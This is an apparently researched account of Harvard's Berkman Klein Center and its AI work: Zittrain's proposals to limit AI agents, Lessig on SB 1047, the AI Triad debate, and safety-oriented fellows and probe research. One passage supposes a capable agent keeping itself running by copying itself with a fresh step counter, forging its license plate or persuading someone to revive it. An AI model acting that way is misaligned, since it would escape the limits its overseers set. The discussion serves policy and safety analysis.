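He had made that case in July 2024 in an Atlantic article, "We Need to Control AI Agents Now". He explained it at length that October in *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), an episode of a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. Zittrain pictures an agent as a machine with three dials. The first measures how much the user leaves to the agent, as when she states a goal and it chooses the means. The second measures how much it can do outside the chat window, such as ordering pizzas or trading shares. The third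 measures how long it keeps going without anyone's attention, a quality he calls "set-it-and-forget-it". Someone could pay for ten years of computing in advance and leave the agent running. Zittrain imagines a person with a grudge who spends $500 on a "curse", a bot that poses as hundreds of people to harass an enemy wherever he appears online. The bot carries on long after its owner has forgotten the quarrel.

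Agents can also do damage that none of their owners wanted. Zittrain's example is a used book that reached about $2.4 million on Amazon. One seller's program apparently set its price at 99 percent of its rival's. The rival, who probably didn't own a copy and planned to buy one if an order came in, charged about 30 percent more than the first seller. Each rule makes sense alone, but together they multiply the price by about 1.29 (1.3 × 0.99) every round, so a $20 book passes $2 million in fewer than 50 rounds.

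Zittrain compares abandoned agents to space junk, which collides and breaks into more junk that nobody has a duty to clean up. Nobody keeps an inventory of where AI models are running or who set them up, so it may be hard to find the one causing trouble. He therefore wants rules in place before agents become widespread.

He suggests that the companies that supply agents should owe their users loyalty, as a financial adviser does, so that an agent doesn't recommend whatever pays it a commission. Agents should also stop after a set number of steps until a human restarts them, much as internet routers discard a data packet that has made too many hops. And they should carry something like a license plate, which would mark their messages as coming from a machine and let the authorities trace the person responsible without making that person's name public. A pizzeria could then be suspicious if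 an unlabeled agent tried to order a thousand pizzas. To encourage companies to adopt the plates, the law could cap the liability of those that use them.

An alignment researcher would start by changing the AI system itself. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) write in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that much AI research does this, for instance by specifying the system's goals better or making it harder to attack. They think such work can make agents more reliable but may not be enough. Zittrain's examples show why. Both booksellers' programs did what their owners wanted, as does the bot that carries out a curse, so perfect alignment with the user would not have prevented either harm.

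A capable agent trying to keep running could evade Zittrain's limits by starting a copy of itself with a fresh counter, forging a license plate, or persuading someone to revive it. The limits would work well on careless software but badly on such an agent, so a safety researcher would want alignment as well.

His proposals do overlap with the safety side's work on governance. Zittrain credits Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, one of the grantees of the center's first AI fund. Chan and his colleagues argued in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that regulators need ways to identify the people who use agents to cause harm. The center publicized Zittrain's argument, as it had Zuckerman's, so its publicity is weak evidence of which view it prefers.

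### Lawrence Lessig on whistleblowers and SB 1047

Lessig, a Harvard law professor whom the center calls a "longtime BKC'er", went further towards the safety side. In June 2024 he told Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco news site, that he was representing 15 former OpenAI employees without charge. One was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, although he expected refusing to cost him about $1.7 million in equity. Kokotajlo and 12 other current or former employees of AI companies had just published an open letter demanding a "right to warn" the public. The dangers they listed included losing control of AI, which could end in human extinction.

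Lessig argued that California treats vested options as wages, and that an employer can't make departing workers sign away their right to speak before paying them wages they have already earned. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, but Lessig's clients still feared lawsuits. Lessig could take the case without sharing their forecasts, but he said he wanted them free to identify risks that companies were not dealing with properly, "given the potential threat of AI technology".

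In August 2024, Lessig supported SB 1047, a California bill on the most advanced AI models. In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, Lessig (2024) explained that the bill covered models that cost at least $100 million to train, or $10 million to fine-tune. Their developers would have to adopt and follow safety protocols, including a way to shut down models under their control. The protocols were meant to prevent "critical harm", such as weapons that cause mass casualties or cyberattacks on infrastructure that cause more than $500 million in damage. Outside auditors would eventually review the protocols, and the bill would legally protect employees who reported violations.

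Several members of Congress objected that the bill dealt with "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. They were making the ethics side's complaint about priorities, this time against a bill that the companies also opposed. Lessig answered that nobody rejects a bill on wildfires because it doesn't address floods. California had introduced more than 50 AI bills that year, many of them about the harms his opponents had listed. He also pointed out that the bill was not directly about extinction.

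The wildfire reply fails if lawmakers have time for only one kind of bill. In California, at least, they evidently had time for both.

Lessig also signed a joint letter to the state's leaders with Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who works on keeping AI under human control. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and warned that some catastrophic risks could emerge within years. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. Lessig later joined the same three scientists in supporting another California bill (Hinton, Bengio and colleagues, *The Merits of SB 813*).

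Zittrain and Lessig disagree about another safety proposal, for governments to monitor the chips and data centers that companies use to train powerful models. By Zittrain's account in the center's 2024 review, Lessig strongly favors this, even though he worries a great deal about governments using technology against their citizens. Zittrain is "deeply skeptical". He thinks that effective monitoring would give the state too much power to watch private computing. He also doubts that it would work, because developers may find alternatives to today's chips or spread training across many machines, and he thinks it would miss most harmful uses of existing models. He accepts that it might help with special risks from the most powerful models, perhaps including superintelligence.

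### Criticism from the safety side

Some people on the safety side noticed Schneier's change of heart. On LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI risk write, a commenter discussing the *Statement on AI Extinction* called his blog post "something like a retraction". The description is roughly fair, but it has nothing to do with the center.

Two volunteers who had helped collect signatures for the statement replied in TIME to the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They also rejected the suspicion that the statement was an industry ploy, since most signatories, themselves included, were academics who did not work for industry. They were answering critics in general, and Häggström was criticizing ethics researchers in general, so neither reply nor criticism was an attack on the center. A better starting point for criticizing the center from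 the safety side would be how little its early AI fund spent on long-term risk.

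## 2025 to 2026: the AI Triad and closer ties with safety researchers

In 2025 the center began to bring together the rival camps in the AI debate. It has since based a panel, a law school course and a fellowship priority on the AI Triad, Zittrain's division of the debate into accelerationists, safetyists and skeptics. Over the same period it appointed several people who work on AI safety and started its own technical research on AI agents.

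Zittrain sometimes uses geography to explain the scheme. He meets people in Berkeley who fear that AI will end in catastrophe, and people across the bay in San Francisco who are trying to speed up AI development. The skeptics think both groups exaggerate and see AI as one more technology that reinforces existing hierarchies.

### The panel of November 2025

Zittrain moderated a discussion on November 5, 2025, among an accelerationist, a safetyist and a skeptic. In its announcement, *AI Triad*, the Berkman Klein Center promised to explore where the three camps "most productively disagree". Jason Crawford, the accelerationist, founded the Roots of Progress Institute. Brian McGrail, the safetyist, worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the group behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Amba Kak, the skeptic, co-leads the AI Now Institute, which received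 a grant from Berkman Klein's first AI fund.

The details come from Alma Mater's *AI Triad*, a summary by students who report on academic events. It paraphrases the speakers and describes the rock band Buffalo Springfield as a philosopher, so its exact wording is weak evidence of what the speakers said.

Crawford compared AI with the steam engine. Engines automated physical labor and AI may automate mental labor, so he thinks AI could begin a new age after the agricultural and industrial ones. Economic growth sped up in each earlier age, and he speculated that an intelligence age might sustain growth of 20 percent a year, enough to double the economy in less than four years.

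McGrail accepted much of this and found it alarming. He thought that if AI automates mental work within five to ten years, it could cause upheaval like that of the industrial revolution in a fraction of the time. He argued that even a 10 percent chance of catastrophe justifies precautions, just as a 10 percent chance of a crash would for someone about to board a plane. In the students' account, he offered no argument for that figure. He proposed relatively mild measures: more openness from leading developers, outside audits, and tests before release, without heavy regulation for now. He also disliked the race among private labs and thought the government might have to slow it down.

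According to the students, McGrail named California's SB 1047 as a model for federal transparency rules. This may be a mistake for SB 53. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 five weeks before the panel. *The Age of AI Anxiety* (Tran, 2025) describes SB 53 as a compromise that strengthened transparency and whistleblower protection while easing the burden on companies. SB 53 fits McGrail's other remarks better, but the Action Fund had co-sponsored SB 1047, so he may have meant that bill.

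Kak objected to the word "transformational" because it carries unexamined assumptions. In her view, companies have come to equate progress in AI with scale, which only a few giant companies can afford. She thinks the resulting concentration is bad for markets, democracy and national security, the last because a few companies become single points of failure. Zittrain asked whether it would help if people could run advanced models locally. Kak answered that access to a model doesn't give anyone a fair share of its value. She wanted to go back to 2012, when an image-recognition program called AlexNet set off the present boom, and reconsider the research paths that a commitment to decentralization might have favored.

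McGrail agreed with Kak that concentrated power is a major threat, and he suggested antitrust action. The students record no view from Crawford on this point. But Kak was talking about companies that already dominate the market, while McGrail was imagining a single company that uses superintelligent AI to dominate everyone. Their aims may also conflict, because breaking up the dominant companies could leave more labs in the race that McGrail wants to slow.

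Zittrain had invited the panel to improve on his labels, and Kak suggested looking for more optimistic ones. She thinks AI's current path is broken and building an alternative takes "audacious hope". Someone with that view could reasonably dislike being called a "skeptic". When Zittrain asked the audience to hum for the camp they belonged to, some people were unsure and some fit more than one.

### The course and its speakers

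In spring 2026 Zittrain, Joseph and Jordi Weinstock taught a course on the scheme. According to the Berkman Klein Center's course description, *Debates On Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the course would include guests from each camp. The description also lists five sessions in an accompanying speaker series. It doesn't assign the speakers to camps, but the session titles and the speakers' other work give some indication of where they belong.

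Safetyists were well represented among the speakers. Gabriel Weil spoke about tort law as a way to reduce catastrophic risk, and Tyler Whitmer about lawsuits aimed at making AI safe. Nathan Calvin, whose group Encode had co-sponsored SB 1047, shared a session on frontier policy with Fin Moorhouse. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who opposed SB 1047 and praised SB 53, was probably the closest to an accelerationist. He appeared with Ketan Ramakrishnan and with Tim Hwang, the first director of the center's 2017 fund. Neel Guha spoke about new ways of studying law at scale, a topic not tied to any camp.

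None of the titles mentions bias, labor or surveillance. The list is incomplete, since Amelia Miller, a fellow who coaches people on their relationships with chatbots, also spoke to the class, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *BKC's 3 Questions Video Series* (2026). Still, the skeptics seem to have been the least represented, even though the center spent its first five years of AI research mostly on their questions.

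### Two kinds of skeptic

The skeptics are the Triad's weakest category because it combines two separate claims, that AI will not transform the world and that present harms should come first. The Berkman Klein Center's call for fellows attributes both claims to skeptics, who see AI as "incremental" and "over-hyped" but dangerous in the near term. The course description also attributes both to them. The panel's announcement described skeptics more broadly, as people who reject stories of salvation and doom and attend to inequality.

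Neither claim implies the other. An investor who thinks AI shares are overpriced may have no interest in biased hiring. Kak thinks AI companies are powerful enough to endanger democracy, which would be an odd belief for someone who considers the technology overhyped. Tran's examples of skeptics are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal" technology, like the internet or electricity. By Tran's account, they deny that AI is exceptional. That is a much weaker claim than denying that it will matter, since electricity had enormous effects.

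If AI agents now do the work of junior engineers, that counts against the claim that the technology is incremental, but not against the view that present harms should come first. People who hold that view have more to worry about as systems become more capable, since companies will use them in more places.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) uses a better category for the third camp, "critical AI scholars", defined by its concern with present harms and power. The paper compares one text from each camp: a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which calls for communities to have a say in technology and the right to refuse it. Oldenburg and Papyshev asked what future each text describes,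 whom it treats as important, what role it gives to science and how much it says people can still change.

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts recognize AI as transformative. If so, the center's definition gets the third camp wrong. But the passages they quote from DAIR are mostly about how researchers should work and who should control technology, so they support this conclusion only weakly. Oldenburg and Papyshev also acknowledge that three texts can't represent three movements. Their most interesting finding is that all three camps expect a fixed future unless people adopt their remedy, whether that is a global off-switch, free markets or organizing from below.

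Another proposal, *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, defines its third camp as people who worry about AI and power. Kak would fit easily in that camp.

The scheme may still be useful for arranging a debate. Tran, who spent the summer of 2025 as a fellow of both the center and an alignment group, used it to argue for an alliance between safetyists and skeptics. She compared this alliance to the Black and white meatpacking workers who organized together in the 1940s because they were fighting the same employers. She gave SB 53 as her first example of what such an alliance could achieve, and her next goal was to break up the ownership of chips, cloud computing and AI models. Her argument relies only on the claim about present harms, so the confusion over transformation doesn't weaken it.

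### Jeffrey Snover's dictionary

Jeffrey Snover, a retired engineer who invented Microsoft's PowerShell, became a fellow in March 2026 to build what he calls an AI Triad Rosetta Stone. Snover thinks the camps argue badly because they use the same words for different things. He sorts their disagreements into those about goals and values, those about facts, and those about method, meaning how people interpret the data they have.

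The dispute over extinction involves questions of fact, values and method. Whether warnings about extinction draw money away from work on bias is a question of fact, and researchers have begun to measure it. How much weight to give people who do not exist yet is a question of values. Whether anyone can responsibly put a probability on an event that has never happened is a question of method. More data may not help answer it, because the two sides disagree about what would count as data.

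Snover planned a survey of existing frameworks, a synthesis, workshops to test it and a toolkit by the end of 2026. So far he has built a taxonomy of 24 common terms with 45 standardized meanings, which he describes in *“Risk” vs. “Risk” vs. “Risk”*. When lawmakers call for "oversight" of AI, he writes, a safetyist pictures a kill switch, an accelerationist pictures an audit after release, and a skeptic pictures a decision by the affected community. His software prevents a program from using such a word until someone has chosen one of its meanings.

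A word has to pass four tests to be included. All the camps must use it, none may dominate its use, the meanings must be far enough apart, and a person must approve the result. Snover tests for dominance with Shannon entropy, which is highest when use is evenly spread, and requires at least 0.60. If one camp accounted for 90 percent of a word's uses and the others for 5 percent each, the word would fail. "Compute" passed this test but failed the one for distinct meanings, because everyone meant roughly the same thing by it. If the software can't determine which meaning a writer intended, it marks the word as ambiguous.

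This is careful work, and Snover doesn't claim that it settles which camp is right. But the entries he prints omit one of the best-known examples of the camps talking past one another, which his dictionary is meant to expose. He gives "safety" two meanings for safetyists and one for accelerationists, but none for the skeptics, who have long argued that biased software is a safety problem too. Under "risk", he lists the skeptics' meaning as monopoly and capture, with no mention of discrimination.

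In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, Snover (2026) argues that an AI model is a component, like a hard disk, and that only whole systems can be safe or unsafe. A program that can output only "hot dog" or "not hot dog" is harmless however clever the model inside it is. The same model may kill someone if it is put in charge of diagnoses in a rural emergency room. This view should appeal to ethics researchers, who have long asked where companies use a model and on whom.

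It is incomplete as an answer to the safety side, because a capable agent with the wrong goals might work against the engineer who monitors it, while a hard disk doesn't. And companies are selling agents because these systems can do much more than narrow tasks such as labeling sausages. Snover also wants to be an honest broker, and he joked to a reader that he may have overestimated how many people want to understand other people. That role is harder for someone who has called one camp's central phrase a category error.

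### Fellows and research on agents

Tran's fellowship is the earliest clear tie between the center and an alignment organization. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative ran it as part of a summer program in AI safety for up to 15 people. According to a LessWrong announcement by Emre, an organizer there, fellows received $8,000 for two months and had mentors from places such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and MIRI. Those who held the joint fellowship with the center could also use Harvard's offices. The tie was small, and the initiative seems to have done most of the organizing.

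The Berkman Klein Center's appointments in spring 2026 strengthened its ties with safety researchers. *BKC Announces New Fellows for Spring 2026* lists Stephen Casper, who leads a research stream at MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, and writes for the International AI Safety Report. At the center he planned to work on technical problems facing the new institutions that govern AI. Kerrick Staley came to study how people can monitor and control agents that behave maliciously "by accident or design". Sam Suri's work on confining misaligned models followed in the autumn.

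Casper and Staley were two of 14 fellows who started that spring. The center still appointed rights researchers alongside safety researchers. The other new fellows included Rebecca MacKinnon, a longtime campaigner for human rights online; Mara Bolis, who studies how generative AI affects women's lives; and Aaron Alva, who wanted to find effective ways to enforce the European Union's AI Act.

The center's own projects are stronger evidence, because its scientists choose them. Joseph (2026) describes two. One measures and controls the agency of AI agents, and the other tries to detect changes in a model's loyalty by checking whether it is following the user's instructions or ones its maker trained into it. The first takes a technical approach to Zittrain's worry about agents that nobody is watching. The second develops his old argument that technology companies owe their users loyalty, and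 it would interest anyone who fears that a model may be serving hidden aims. A summer internship notice from the center warned, as an alignment lab might, that agents already act in ways "we cannot yet measure, predict, or govern".

### Joseph changes his assessment of agents

Joseph's opinion of agents changed greatly in about a year. In the Berkman Klein Center's review of 2024, he recalled asking Google's new research tool for a syllabus for his course on agents, only for it to reply that, as a language model, it couldn't help. He called agents "too brittle" and doubted that more computing power and better data would fix such problems. He feared that ordinary users, such as his father, would give up on them.

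When the course began in spring 2025, Joseph and Zittrain had an agent order cookies for the class. Joseph had to step in several times, including when it tried to have them delivered to Portugal. By January 2026 he thought agents had passed the "interesting demo" stage. He judged tools such as Claude Code to be better at writing code and at designing and running experiments than most junior engineers and researchers he had worked with. For the new course he was considering having an agent take the law school admission test instead of ordering cookies. "The bitter lesson continues," he wrote, alluding to the idea that general methods with more computing power beat human ingenuity, which he had doubted a year earlier.

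Some of the difference comes from the test, since a skilled programmer using a coding tool is an easier case than somebody's father using a consumer product. Joseph still thinks agents need a lot of supervision. His worry is about adoption rather than extinction, but it has reversed. In 2024 he feared that people would not adopt agents, and now he struggles to see how white-collar workers who don't adopt them will keep up.

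### How TalkTuner reads a chatbot's guesses

The center's best example of safety techniques serving a fairness concern is TalkTuner, the dashboard that shows what a chatbot has inferred about its user. Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, both faculty associates of the center, built it with colleagues at Harvard's Insight and Interaction Lab. The center's notice *Inside the Black Box* credits both the center's researchers and the lab, but a center notice from February 2026 credits only the lab.

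The team describes the method in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). It works roughly like this.

1. The researchers needed conversations with users whose traits they already knew, so they had language models play people of a given age, gender, education and social class.
2. They ran these conversations through an open-source chatbot, a version of Meta's Llama 2, and recorded its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it reads.
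3. For each trait they trained a "probe", a simple classifier that learns how much weight to give each number. If h is the list of activations and w the list of weights, the probe multiplies them pair by pair, adds up the results (w · h) and converts the total into a confidence, such as 85 percent that the user is a woman.
4. They then altered the chatbot's guess by adding a multiple of w to h in the middle of its computation, and checked whether its answers changed to match.
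5. The dashboard displays the probes' readings beside the conversation and lets the user change them.

The fourth step matters most because a probe can find information that a model contains but never uses. If changing the model's guess about a user also changes its advice, the guess was affecting the advice. For example, someone planning a vacation could switch her apparent class from low to high and see whether the recommended hotels improve.

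Nineteen people tried the dashboard. They liked seeing the chatbot's internal guesses, felt more in control, and used the dashboard to find biased answers. The guesses were not equally accurate for men and women, so the dashboard also has a fairness problem. The study shows that users can find bias this way, but nineteen people are far too few to show how common it is. The probes were also trained on invented conversations and may do worse with real ones.

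Safety researchers would like to use similar probes to detect whether a model is deceiving its users. This is harder than guessing a user's age, which can be checked by asking the user, because nobody has a reliable collection of conversations in which a model was deliberately deceptive. The paper's acknowledgements name OpenAI's Superalignment program and Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, among its supporters. Money meant at least partly for controlling future AI therefore helped pay for a tool that exposes stereotypes today, which counts against the claim that safety work takes resources from work on present harms.

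Zittrain discussed the policy questions in The Atlantic in May 2025. In an excerpt the center published as *What AI Thinks It Knows About You*, he calls reading a model's assumptions "just the beginning", because people can also try to make it "believe" something else. Someone then has to decide what the model's assumptions should be, and a company could use the same controls to manipulate customers.

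### Industry partners and "the human experience"

The center also continued to work with industry. It helped start the Institutional Data Initiative, a project at the Harvard Law School Library that publishes public-domain texts for training AI, with Microsoft and OpenAI as partners. Those partnerships may concern people who accused the center's first fund of ethics washing. The project has a public purpose, because smaller companies and independent researchers can use the same texts. But it also helps developers build more capable models, which some safety researchers want them to do more slowly.

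Zittrain seems to have kept speaking out despite the partnership. In a December 2024 Atlantic article about ChatGPT's strange refusal to say his name, he argued that AI companies should reveal their hidden instructions and how they adjust their models, because these choices can be moral as well as technical. He also disclosed in the article that OpenAI supported the library project.

In September 2026 Pascal welcomed the new fellows and referred to the center's "emerging focus on AI and the human experience". The subject had already been a priority in the previous year's call, so this was a change of emphasis. Neither a bias audit nor an alignment test would answer its questions, such as how AI affects friendship or creativity. The center also continued its work on rights. Christian Sandvig, who wrote a book on auditing AI, came to work on young people's safety. Danielle Davis Canty came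 to study what happens when AI systems absorb sacred expression, starting with Black Christian communities.

Zittrain said in the same announcement that the specifics of technology had shifted over the center's 30 years but the need for "timeless values and rigor" remained. Neither he nor Pascal mentioned catastrophic risk in it. Two days later, the center announced a speaker series called "All Too Human" on its *Artificial Intelligence* page and asked whether AI unsettles people's sense of being central and distinct, as Copernicus once did. The center's November calendar included an event on AI "constitutions", the documents that tell a model how to behave, a workshop on whether a person's relationship with AI is healthy, and a talk by Matt Botvinick of Anthropic about AI and political freedom.
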